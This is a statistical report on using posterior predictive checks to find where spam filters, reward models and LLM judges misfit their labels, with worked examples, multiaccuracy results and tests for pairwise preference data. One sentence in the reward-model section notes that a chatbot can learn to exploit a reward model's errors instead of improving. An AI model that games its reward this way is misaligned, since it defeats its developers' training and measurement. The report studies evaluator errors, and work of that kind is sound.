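# Posterior predictive checks for AI classifiers and reward models: what marginal checks and outcome-conditional checks each detect

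## How predictive checks work and what they are applied to

A posterior predictive check is a Bayesian method for finding where a fitted model goes wrong. The analyst uses the model to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, picks a feature of the data, and checks whether the real data are typical of the simulations in that respect. If a model of daily rainfall almost never simulates a dry month and the real record has four, the model misrepresents how often dry months occur. Statisticians have run such checks on models of death rates, air pollution and court delays. The method also works on classifiers, such as spam filters, and on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. What the check reveals depends on the feature chosen. For a spam filter, an analyst can compare only the overall share of spam or can also compare what the spam messages are like, and a filter can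 pass one comparison and fail the other.

### The models that judge

In this report, an evaluator is any learned model that outputs a verdict or a score. The simplest kind is a classifier. For an input x, such as an email, it outputs p(x), the estimated probability that the label y is 1 (spam) rather than 0 (not spam). People label a set of training emails, and the fitting procedure adjusts the model's parameters θ until p(x) is high for emails labeled 1 and low for the rest.

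A reward model is in effect a classifier. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots to give answers people like. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) translate this method into statistical terms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. In an example from PRISM, a dataset of such comparisons, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source. To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the reward r, and fit the model to thousands of these choices.

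The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to choices. Let x stand for a prompt q together with responses a and b, and let y = 1 if the annotator preferred a. Then

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{e^{r(q,a)} + e^{r(q,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(q,a) - r(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between rewards affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. Fitting the model means maximising the average log-probability of the choices people made. Liu and colleagues note that when r is a linear function of features from the language model, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Methods for checking a logistic regression therefore apply here too. Errors matter more in a reward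 model, though, because developers then train a chatbot to earn high rewards, and the chatbot can learn to exploit those errors instead of improving.

The third kind of evaluator is the LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model with written instructions to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Its developers may not have fitted it to any labels for the task. It often returns only a verdict. To get a p(x), one can read off the probability the model assigns to the word for each verdict, or run the same prompt many times and count how often it gives each verdict. Both methods produce a number between 0 and 1, but how well that number matches what people would decide is an open question.

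### Simulating labels from a fitted model

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution p(θ), which describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone has seen the data. Combining it with the data gives the posterior distribution,

$$p(\theta \mid x, y) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta),$$

where the product runs over the n labelled cases. Parameter values that make the real labels likely get more weight. Now imagine a second set of labels, y^rep, for the same inputs. Averaging the model's predictions over the posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution:

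$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid x, y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x, y)\, d\theta.$$

It contains two sorts of uncertainty, the chance in each label even for a known θ and the remaining ignorance about θ. In practice nobody solves the integral. A check on an evaluator replaces it with simulation:

1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
2. For each real input, compute p(x) under that θ and flip a coin that lands on 1 with that probability. The n results are one replicated data set.
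3. Compute a test quantity T on the replicated labels. It may be a number, such as the share of 1s, or a whole plot.
4. Repeat a few hundred or a few thousand times. The spread of the results is the reference distribution.
5. Compute T on the real labels and see where it falls.

The first step is difficult for a neural network, which usually has one set of weights and no posterior. Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, had a mild version of this problem with models of car choice fitted by maximum likelihood. Brathwaite drew parameters from a normal distribution centred on the best estimate, with a covariance taken from the curvature of the likelihood. A cruder option is to simulate every data set from the single best estimate, which Gelman (2004), in *Exploratory Data Analysis for Complex Models*, counts as an approximate posterior predictive distribution. This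 ignores uncertainty about θ, so the reference distribution tends to be narrower than the full Bayesian one.

The second step holds the inputs fixed because a classifier models labels given inputs and doesn't model which emails people send. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, point out that with such a model one must either condition on the observed inputs or extend the model so that it can generate new ones. Conditioning on the observed inputs is standard, and it is the approach used in *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian modelling.

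When T is a number, analysts often summarise the last step with the posterior predictive p-value,

$$p_B = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid x, y\big),$$

which they estimate as the fraction of replications in which T is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 means that the model almost never produces as much of the feature as the real data have. A value near 1 means that it almost always produces more. Both are warnings. Around 0.5 the real data sit in the middle of the simulations. That is not a 50% probability that the model is right, and 0.5 is not a better mark than 0.3.

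The same fitted model can pass or fail a check depending on the test quantity T. An example in Stan's guide fits a Poisson distribution, whose variance must equal its mean, to counts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. With the mean as T, the p-value is 0.49. With the standard deviation as T, it is 0, because a Poisson distribution with mean 5 has a standard deviation of only about 2.2 and no replication came close to the spread of the real data. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) describes a pass as meaning that the data are consistent with the model, as far as that diagnostic goes.

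Some misfits are easier to see in a plot. Gelman modelled delays in death-penalty appeals in US state courts and plotted real and simulated delays side by side against the year of sentencing. In the first years, the real delays were visibly shorter than the simulated ones. After seeing this, he measured the gap by counting the cases with a delay of ten years or more. The real data had 26 such cases, while the 200 simulated data sets had a median of 79 and all had more than 26. Under the definition above, the p-value is 1. Gelman reports the opposite tail, which is below 0.005, so it helps to check which tail an author uses.

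### How the method developed

George Box argued that estimating a model's parameters and criticising the model are separate jobs. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) he split the joint distribution of data and parameters into two factors,

$$p(y, \theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\, p(y).$$

Statisticians use the posterior p(θ | y) for estimation and the predictive distribution p(y), which they can compute before seeing any data, for criticizing the model. *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives a small example in which the prior for a success rate has a mean of 0.2 and ten trials follow. If three succeed, the model gives a total probability of 0.42 to outcomes no more likely than this one, which is no reason to doubt the model. If eight succeed, the figure is 0.0013, which casts doubt on the prior in particular. Calculating the posterior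 would not reveal this problem, because Bayes' theorem produces a plausible-looking curve in both cases.

A predictive check can test a model without comparing it to a rival. Box used an example to show why it is not enough to compare several models and keep the most probable. Three candidates might have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, and the third could still be a thousand times less probable than a fourth model that nobody had thought of.

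Box's version draws parameters from the prior, which is a problem when the prior is only a placeholder. Stan's guide includes a football model whose supposedly uninformative prior simulates matches with score differences in the thousands. Any real season would look wildly different from these simulations, however well the model fitted the results after being trained on them. Priors over the weights of a large network, where there are any, are hardly more believable.

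Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, conditioned on the observed data instead, which gave the posterior predictive check its formal definition. Blei (2011), in *Posterior Predictive Checks*, compares the two versions. Rubin asks what we would expect to see if the study that produced the data were run again. To answer this, the analyst must choose a statistic that captures the relevant kind of similarity and decide what counts as running the study again. The drawback is that the analyst uses the same data twice, first to fit the model and then to check it.

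The version in general use comes from *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996), which credits Guttman with the first posterior predictive assessment in 1967. It grew out of a problem with brain scans, where a model had to reconstruct an image with no negative values from gamma-ray counts in 22,464 bins. The best image had a chi-squared misfit, the sum of squared and scaled gaps between data and prediction, of about 30,000. Anything above about 23,000 was clearly too large, but nobody knew whether 22,000 or 20,000 would be good. The usual benchmark is the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters, and it was unclear what to subtract for a continuous image under that constraint. Gelman recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that he solved this by averaging over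 the posterior by simulation, that his thesis advisor, Rubin, recognised the method as a posterior predictive check, and that several journals rejected the resulting paper.

Its main novelty is a test quantity D(y; θ) that depends on the parameters as well as the data. For an evaluator, one choice is the sum of the squared residuals (y − p(x))², each divided by the label's variance p(x)(1 − p(x)). For every draw of θ, the analyst computes D on both the replicated and the real labels. The p-value is the fraction of draws in which the replicated value is at least as large as the real one. This measures the gap between the data and the model itself, rather than the model's best fit, which older tests used.

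The two can differ somewhat. Gelman and colleagues applied several versions to a model of deaths among insured people at 30 ages, in which the death rate had to rise with age at an increasing pace. They kept the number of people insured at each age fixed and simulated only the deaths, much as one keeps the emails fixed and simulates only the labels. The p-value was 16% under a classical approximation for the best fit, 10% under the posterior predictive version, and 6.3% under the version that depends on parameters. The three statisticians preferred the word "assessment" to "testing" because none of these p-values settles whether the model is true. They wanted to know in what respects the model failed, and their plots showed most of the misfit at the higher ages.

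### Four kinds of check

After simulating labels, an analyst must decide what to compare. Brathwaite sorts the options by the distribution they examine: the outcomes alone (P(Y)), the outcomes given the inputs (P(Y | X)), or the inputs given the outcomes (P(X | Y)). A check within groups falls between the first two.

Suppose a spam filter has learned only that messages with links are more often spam. It gives p(x) = 0.6 to a message with a link and 0.2 to any other. The test set has 1,000 human-labelled messages in two languages.

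| Messages | Number | p(x) | Expected spam under the filter | Real spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with link | 400 | 0.6 | 240 | 270 |
| English, no link | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 90 |
| Portuguese, with link | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 30 |
| Portuguese, no link | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 10 |

The **marginal check** tests whether the filter predicts the right total amount of spam. About 95% of replicated data sets contain between 372 and 428 spam messages, and the real number, 400, is at the centre of that range. This is weak evidence for the filter, because one that ignored its input and gave every message a probability of 0.4 would do just as well. *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence* (2026) likewise warns against bar graphs of binary outcomes because even an intercept-only model can match them. The check is even less informative for a reward model.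 If the two responses appear in random order, people choose the first about half the time, and the Bradley–Terry probabilities also average about a half whatever the rewards are, since swapping the responses turns p(x) into 1 − p(x).

A **grouped check** tests whether the amount of spam is right within each part of the data. The analyst splits the real and replicated data by some variable and repeats the marginal check in each part. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017) does this by world region for a model of air pollution. Splitting the mail by language reveals errors in the filter that cancel in the total. For Portuguese, the replications mostly contain 68 to 92 spam messages, but the real number is 40. For English, they mostly contain 295 to 345, but the real number is 360.

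An **outcome-given-input check** measures how often the label is 1 among messages with a given score or feature. When the analyst groups messages by score, the filter is calibrated, meaning that a share p of the messages given probability p are spam: 300 of the 500 messages with a score of 0.6 are spam, as are 100 of the 500 with a score of 0.2. But when the analyst groups them by language, the residuals average −0.2 for Portuguese and +0.05 for English. With binary labels, a grouped check on an input feature is a coarse version of this check. The two differ in practice when the score takes thousands of distinct values and there are no natural groups to count in.

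The traditional remedy is to group the scores into bins, but the plot then depends on where the bin edges fall. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing bar graphs and binned plots with a calibration plot based on the pool adjacent violators algorithm. The algorithm sorts the cases by p(x) and merges neighbours wherever the observed share of 1s would fall as p(x) rises, which produces a rising staircase. Bands around the diagonal show how far a perfectly calibrated model's staircase would stray by chance.

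The **inputs-given-outcome check** compares the messages whose real label is 1 (spam) with those whose simulated label is 1. Portuguese messages make up 10% of the real spam and about 20% of the simulated spam, with 95% of replications between 17% and 23%. Legitimate mail differs in the other direction, with Portuguese messages making up 27% of the real group and about 20% of the simulated group. An advantage of this check is that the analyst can look at the groups before deciding what to measure. For a reward model, the groups would be comparisons in which people, or the simulation, preferred the first response, and an analyst might plot how much longer that response is than its rival. If the gap is wider in the simulated group, the reward model overrates length.

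### A misfit and a change in the mail

All of these checks aim to detect misfit, which occurs when p(x) differs from the real share of 1s among inputs like x. A filter's inputs can also change while the share of spam among messages of each type stays the same. Suppose the share of messages with links rises from 50% to 80% next month, while the language mix stays the same among messages with links and among those without. The share of spam then rises from 40% to 52%, and the share of spam messages containing a link rises from 75% to 92%. Someone who compares the two months' spam will see a large change and may blame the filter, though it has made no new error of this kind. The right comparison is with labels simulated at the new month's inputs, which also come out 52% spam, with links in 92% of the spam messages.

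A change in the mix is harmless only where p(x) was already right. Suppose instead that the share of Portuguese mail rises from a fifth to a half, with everything else as in the table. The filter still predicts 400 spam messages in 1,000, but only about 325 arrive, so the marginal check fails badly. The failure comes from the same error on Portuguese mail that was present when the check passed.

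## What the mathematics says each check can detect

The spam filter's error on Portuguese mail has appeared as three gaps. Portuguese messages make up 10% of the real spam but 20% of the simulated spam, and 27% of the real legitimate mail but 20% of the simulated legitimate mail. Their residuals average −0.2. All three gaps measure the same error on different scales, and the algebra that connects them also determines most of what each check can detect.

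### The average residual

Let f(x) be any feature of the input, for example 1 for a Portuguese message and 0 for any other, or the length of an answer in words. Write E for the average over a very large number of cases. Among cases with real label 1, the average of f is

$$E[f(x) \mid y=1] = \frac{E[f(x)\,y]}{E[y]},$$

because multiplying by y removes the cases labelled 0. A simulated label is 1 with probability p(x), so among the simulated positives the average is E[f(x)p(x)]/E[p(x)]. If the model has the overall rate right, the two denominators agree, and subtracting gives

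$$\text{real} - \text{simulated} = \frac{E\big[f(x)\,(y - p(x))\big]}{E[y]}.$$

The numerator is the average residual, weighted by the feature. For the spam filter it is (40 − 80)/1,000 = −0.04, since 40 of the Portuguese messages were spam and the filter predicted 80. Dividing by the spam rate of 0.4 gives −0.10, the gap between 10% and 20% in the spam. Dividing by 0.6, the share of legitimate mail, and reversing the sign gives the gap of 7 points in the legitimate mail. Dividing by 0.2, the share of mail in Portuguese, gives the average residual of −0.2 for Portuguese messages.

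If f(x) = 1 for every input, the numerator becomes E[y] − E[p(x)], which is the marginal check. (The full ratio would be useless here, because a constant has the same average in every group.) *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) calls a predictor with no such gap "accurate in expectation" and treats this as the weakest condition in this area.

If the overall rates differ, a slightly longer formula still holds exactly. Let m be the average of f among the simulated positives. Then E[(f(x) − m)p(x)] = 0 by the definition of m, and so

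$$\text{real} - \text{simulated} = \frac{E\big[(f(x)-m)\,(y-p(x))\big]}{E[y]}.$$

If the residuals average to zero both overall and when weighted by a feature f, the average of f can't differ between real and simulated positives. So an inputs-given-outcome check on f can't detect anything, on average, that residuals weighted by f would miss. Its practical advantage is that the analyst can look at the cases before choosing a feature.

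### A model that overrates long answers

Suppose people have judged 1,000 answers, 500 long and 500 short, and accepted half of each kind. A model that decides whether to accept answers gives p(x) = 0.7 to every long answer and 0.3 to every short one.

The number of acceptances in a replicated data set has a mean of 500 × 0.7 + 500 × 0.3 = 500 and a variance of 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 210, so its standard deviation is 14.5. The real total is also about 500, so the marginal check passes. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the expected totals would still match even with a million answers. A model that gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would also pass.

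The simulated number of long answers among the acceptances has a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 10.2. The data should contain about 250, nearly ten standard deviations lower. Long answers make up 70% of the simulated acceptances and 50% of the real ones. The identity gives the same gap of −0.2, which is the weighted residual, (250 − 350)/1,000 = −0.1, divided by the acceptance rate of 0.5.

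Smaller errors are harder to find, because the real count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the model gave 0.56 and 0.44, the expected gap would be 30 acceptances, and a check at the usual 5% level would catch it about three times in four. With 0.52 and 0.48 it would catch the error about one time in seven. (Both figures treat the model as fixed and the labels as independent.)

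### Multiaccuracy: many features at once

An analyst who suspects length can check length. For errors that nobody suspects, the theory uses a whole class of features. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, adapt a definition from research on fairness. A predictor is multiaccurate for a class C, up to a tolerance α, if

$$E\big[c(x)\,(p(x)-y)\big] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C,$$

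where each c takes values between −1 and 1. If C contains the negative of each of its members, the condition limits errors in both directions. With only the constants 1 and −1 in C, this is the marginal check. With every group that some combination of language, length, topic and sender defines, it is a large set of overlapping grouped checks. By the identity, an inputs-given-outcome check on all features in C is a test of multiaccuracy, as long as the overall rate is right. C can't contain every possible function, because passing would then require knowing every label, and no small sample can supply that.

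The link to simulated data comes from separate work in theoretical computer science. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patient files whose outcomes are either all real or all simulated from the program's probabilities, and the program passes if the board cannot tell which. This is a predictive check with the board's judgement as the test quantity.

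Dwork and colleagues prove that if the board sees only files and outcomes, passing is equivalent to multiaccuracy, for closely matched classes of tests and groups. To prove that passing implies multiaccuracy, they use the test "the case is in group S and its label is 1". When S is the long answers, this is true of 25% of all real cases and 35% of all simulated ones. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by the group's share of the data, 0.5, gives 0.20, which is the difference between the model's 70% rate of label 1 among long answers and the real rate of 50%. A predictor that passes this test for every group in C, with a tolerance scaled to the smallest group, is therefore multiaccurate for C.

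The other direction starts from an arbitrary yes-or-no test A(x, y). It splits the inputs into those where A gives "yes" if the label is 1 and those where A gives "yes" if the label is 0. The two groups may overlap. If the predictor is right on average in both, then A has nothing to go on. A similar argument covers any numerical test quantity that is an average of some g(x, y) over single cases. Since y is 0 or 1, g(x, y) = g(x, 0) + y(g(x, 1) − g(x, 0)), and therefore

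$$E[g(x,y)] - E[g(x,y^{\text{rep}})] = E\Big[\big(g(x,1)-g(x,0)\big)\,(y-p(x))\Big].$$

So every such check is a residual check on some feature, however the analyst came up with it.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same step to the loss, or penalty, for a decision by comparing it on real and simulated labels. This is a multiaccuracy check if a fixed rule chooses the decision from the input, and a calibration check if the decision depends only on p(x). The paper combines the two by measuring how much worse a rule does than the model's own best decisions, and comparing that difference on real and simulated labels. Multiaccuracy and calibration together guarantee that the differences agree. A 2026 paper by Casacuberta and colleagues proves the converse, that agreement requires a form of both. The proof needs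 a loss with some decision whose penalty doesn't depend on the label, such as predicting 0.5 under squared error.

The choice of C matters even for a single variable like length. Comparing the mean length of real and simulated acceptances checks one feature, while comparing their length histograms checks one feature per bar. A model that overrates very short and very long answers and underrates those in between can pass the mean check and fail the histogram check. Gopalan and colleagues construct an extreme case. Their predictor has no error against any feature in a class, even among cases with the same score, but it still fails a check built from one of those features through a fourth-power loss.

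Kim and colleagues train a second model, an auditor, to predict the residuals from the inputs, so nobody has to list the features in advance. They then test whether the auditor's predictions correlate with the residuals. They used simple auditors, ridge regression and decision trees. An auditor flexible enough to memorise noise will seem to find errors in any model, so their procedure tests each finding on fresh labels. A pass means only that the auditor used found no errors with the number of labels available.

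### Why a predictor can be multiaccurate and useless

A check can miss an important error if its class of features doesn't capture that error. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, every true probability is 0.5, but the predictor assigns 0 or 1 at random. Any simple group contains about as many 1s as 0s, so the group's average prediction is close to the true 0.5 even though every individual prediction is wrong.

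A milder version is a model that gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1 at random to answers that people accept half the time. The model predicts the right number of acceptances and the right share of long answers among them. A calibration plot shows the error, because people accept only 50% of the answers scored 0.9. An inputs-given-outcome check also shows it if the analyst uses the score as the feature. The average score is (0.9² + 0.1²)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82 among simulated acceptances and 0.50 among real ones.

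Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, prove a more worrying result. For some classes, a predictor can be multiaccurate while its scores carry no information about the labels, even though one simple rule in the class agrees with the labels 75% of the time. A small case with the same property shows how this can happen. Suppose people accept 75% of long answers and 25% of short ones, and the model gives only scores of 0 and 1:

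| Answers | Number | p(x) | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 375 | 1 | 250 |
| Long | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| Short | 125 | 1 | 0 |
| Short | 375 | 0 | 125 |

The model predicts 500 acceptances, and 500 occur. It predicts that 375 of these will be long, and 375 are. But people accept exactly half of the answers with score 1 and half of those with score 0, so the scores don't help predict which answers people will accept. Someone who ignored the model and accepted every long answer would be right three times out of four.

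Casacuberta and colleagues show that if a predictor is both multiaccurate for a class and calibrated overall, then accepting whenever its prediction p(x) is above 0.5 does at least as well as the best rule in the class. Neither condition is enough alone, which is a good reason to run a calibration plot alongside any check on input features.

Multicalibration is stricter because it requires residuals to average to about zero within every group at every score. It corresponds to a medical board that sees both the program's prediction and the outcome in each file. Multicalibration rules out errors like the filter's, whose scores were calibrated overall but not within Portuguese mail.

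### Density ratios and the base rate

Medical statisticians developed their own inputs-given-outcome test because of how they collect data. In a case-control study, researchers recruit a fixed number of people with a disease (the cases) and a fixed number without it (the controls), then measure their characteristics. The share of cases depends on the study's budget rather than on how common the disease is, so a marginal check has no meaning. All the information is in how the inputs differ between the two groups.

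Qin and Zhang (1997), in *A goodness-of-fit test for logistic regression models based on case-control data*, start from what logistic regression implies about that difference. Let g₁ and g₀ be the densities of x among cases and controls, and let π be the share of cases. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{g_1(x)}{g_0(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Logistic regression makes the log odds linear, log(p(x)/(1 − p(x))) = β₀ + βᵀx. Taking logarithms gives

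$$\log\frac{g_1(x)}{g_0(x)} = \alpha + \beta^{\top}x, \qquad \alpha = \beta_0 + \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The model is right only if the log of the density ratio is a straight line in x. Qin and Zhang test this without assuming a shape for either density. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov-type statistic measures the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distribution curves for x among the controls, the observed curve and the one the fitted model implies when it uses cases and controls together. A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on artificial data sets, shows how large a distance chance alone would produce.

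This test also comes down to residuals. The model-based curve gives each person, case or control, a weight of (1 − p(xᵢ))/n₀, where n₀ is the number of controls. The observed curve gives a weight of (1 − yᵢ)/n₀. For a single input variable, the distance between the curves at a point t is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n_0}\left|\sum_{i:\,x_i \le t}\big(y_i - p(x_i)\big)\right|,$$

and the statistic, apart from a scaling factor, is the largest value of this over all t. In other words, it tests multiaccuracy for every feature of the form "x is at most t". Bondell (2007), in *Testing goodness-of-fit in logistic case-control studies*, compares smoothed density estimates instead of cumulative curves and arrives at a quadratic form in the logistic residuals. In Bondell's comparisons this had much better power than earlier case-control tests.

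*A Goodness of Fit Test for Multiplicative-Intercept Risk Models* (Zhang, 2000) extends the test beyond the linear form to models in which the odds are a constant multiplied by some other function of the inputs. *Assessing Goodness-of-Fit of Generalized Logit Models Based on Case-Control Data* (Zhang, 2002) extends it to more than two outcomes, which would suit a judge whose verdicts are win, tie and loss.

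All of these tests leave α free. An error in the model's intercept changes only α, so it just moves the line up or down. Suppose people accept 50% of long answers and 20% of short ones, but the model's intercept is too high and it predicts 80% and 50%. Among 1,000 answers, half of them long, people accept 350 and the model predicts 650. Yet the density ratio for long answers is four times the ratio for short ones in both the real and the simulated data. A case-control test therefore doesn't detect the error, while the marginal check fails by about 20 standard deviations.

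Directly comparing real and simulated acceptances detects part of this error, since long answers make up 71% of the real acceptances and 62% of the simulated ones. But this comparison can miss a model that scores every answer too high. If people accept half of the long answers and half of the short ones, and the model gives every answer 0.7, long answers make up half of the acceptances and half of the rejections in both the real and the simulated data. Only the totals differ, with 500 real acceptances against 700 expected. The model that overrates long answers gets the total right but the mix of long and short answers wrong.

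The same limitation applies to any test set that developers balance, for example by collecting equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. They can use such a set to check whether a classifier weighs its inputs sensibly, but not whether it will flag the right amount of ordinary traffic.

### Checks that a fitted model cannot fail

A conditional check can be as uninformative as a marginal one if the analyst runs it on the data used for fitting. Suppose a logistic regression has an intercept and features f₁, …, f_k with coefficients β₁, …, β_k. The log-likelihood is

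$$L(\beta) = \sum_i \Big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

and its derivative with respect to the coefficient of fⱼ works out to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_j} = \sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\big(y_i - p(x_i)\big).$$

At the maximum, every derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, which gives the score equations. The equation for the intercept makes the predicted number of positives equal the real number, so the marginal check at the best estimate must pass. The others match the total of each feature fⱼ over the positives, so the mean of fⱼ among the model's positives equals the mean among the real ones. These equalities hold however badly the model describes the data. The model that gave long answers 0.7 must have been trained on other data or in another way, because an unpenalised logistic regression fitted to those 1,000 answers with length as a feature would have given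 0.5.

The model's loss on its own fitting data is equally uninformative. *Testing goodness-of-fit for logistic regression* (2013) warns that with binary labels the deviance, which is twice the negative log-likelihood, depends on the data only through the fitted probabilities. The reason is that the log odds are themselves a weighted sum of the features, so the score equations allow p(xᵢ) to replace yᵢ in the log-likelihood:

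$$L(\hat\beta) = \sum_i \Big[p(x_i) \log p(x_i) + (1-p(x_i))\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the average log-likelihood over labels simulated from the fitted model. The real loss would fall at the centre of the simulated losses whether the fit was excellent or terrible.

With a penalty on the coefficients, the average product of the residual and each feature need not be exactly zero. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if developers add α times the sum of the absolute coefficients to the average loss, this average product is at most α in absolute value. If they instead add a squared penalty of (λ/2)βⱼ² per coefficient, setting the derivative to zero gives an average product of λβⱼ, so the features with the largest coefficients have the largest remaining errors.

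The same algebra applies to the last layer of a neural network classifier, with learned features in place of chosen ones. That layer computes the log odds as a weighted sum of the activations of the layer below, plus a constant. If training reaches a point where the derivatives for the last layer's weights are zero, the residuals on the training data sum to zero when weighted by any one of those activations. When some weighted sum of the activations closely tracks length, a check on length in the training data can detect almost nothing here too.

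But developers often stop training before it converges, or penalise the weights, so the equations hold only roughly. The equations also cover only what the last layer represents linearly, so a network could have a large error on sarcastic Portuguese messages if no weighted sum of activations identifies those messages. A network big enough to memorise its training labels has a residual close to zero on each training case, so it passes every check on those data.

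There is some evidence about how training moves models towards these conditions. *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) proves that the output errors of the best possible predictor, given unlimited data, are uncorrelated with the activations in every hidden layer. In one convolutional network trained for classification, the measured correlations fell steadily during training, but they could still have been some way from zero, and other networks may behave differently. Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) expect common training methods to deliver some form of multiaccuracy but probably not calibration.

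A model can still fail a check on any feature when it is tested against held-out labels, so it is better to run these checks on them. On the fitting data, the informative checks are those on features the model lacks, such as language in the spam filter example.

### What changes when the data are pairs

The marginal check can't detect errors in a reward model's rewards when the responses in each pair are in random order. The Bradley–Terry probability that the first response is preferred then averages one half whatever the rewards are, even for a model that ranks every pair backwards. Annotators also choose the first response half the time, unless its position influences them. The check therefore fails only by chance or because of the annotators' position bias, which makes it fail for every reward model alike.

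Many conditional checks detect nothing for the same reason. Swapping the responses changes the residual from y − p(x) to (1 − y) − (1 − p(x)), which is −(y − p(x)). The residuals therefore cancel when multiplied by any feature that stays the same under a swap, such as the topic of the prompt or the combined length of the responses. If an analyst compared the topics of prompts where people preferred the first response with the topics in the simulations, they would match every time.

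A useful feature has to change sign when the responses trade places. The difference in length does so. Let d be the length of the first response minus the length of the second. The winner is longer than the loser by d if y = 1 and by −d if y = 0, which is (2y − 1)d in both cases. The model's prediction for the same quantity is (2p(x) − 1)d, and so

$$\text{real} - \text{predicted} = E\big[(2y-1)d\big] - E\big[(2p(x)-1)d\big] = 2\,E\big[(y-p(x))\,d\big].$$

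Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons, one response is 100 words longer than the other. People prefer the longer response 55% of the time, but the reward model gives it a probability of 0.7. Real winners are then 10 words longer than losers on average (0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100). The model predicts 40 words, and the average varies by only about 3 words between replicated data sets. To see whether the error is confined to one topic, the analyst can multiply d by an indicator for that topic, because the product still changes sign.

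The same method can check the model's confidence. It compares how often people prefer the higher-reward response with the rate the model predicts, which is the average of the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x). In the example, the predicted rate is 70% and the observed rate is 55%.

Some errors cancel even with features of this kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model and notes that real preferences often violate them. One assumption is that preferences don't run in circles. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 60% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce that, because the three reward differences must add up to zero. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit is 0.5 for all three, and the residuals average +0.1 for each pair, going around the circle. But differences in length, or in any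 other property that each response has by itself, also add up to zero around the circle, so the check on winners and losers passes. Finding the circle requires a feature that depends on the pair, such as which of the two comes next in the order a, b, c, a.

No pairwise check can detect a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, even if the constant differs between prompts, because p(x), the residuals and the simulated labels depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) handles the same ambiguity by requiring the scores of all items to sum to zero, a convention that makes the scores unique but adds no information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by held-out pairwise accuracy, calibration and downstream behaviour, and shouldn't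 read its raw score as an absolute measure of value. Developers who discard every response with a reward below 2, for example, rely on comparisons between prompts that labels from same-prompt pairs can't confirm or refute. To test those comparisons, they would need people to rate single responses or compare responses to different prompts.

### Which misfits each check exposes

A model can pass all of these checks by giving every input the same prediction. In an example from Casacuberta and colleagues' 2026 paper, the input is a string of random bits and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. The label is fully predictable from the input, but a model that always predicts 0.5 is multicalibrated for every single bit, because no single bit carries any information about the label. Its loss on real labels also equals its loss on simulated ones. Finding the error requires either a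 feature that counts the 1s or a rival model that predicts better.

They then improve this model so that it gives 1 when the label is 1 and still gives 0.5 when the label is 0. The new model predicts half of the inputs perfectly and the rest no worse than before. But it predicts 75% positives when only 50% of the labels are positive, so it fails the marginal check that the useless model passed. Predictive checks measure whether a model's probabilities agree with the data, which can be true even of an uninformative model, so they can't replace a comparison of how well two models predict.

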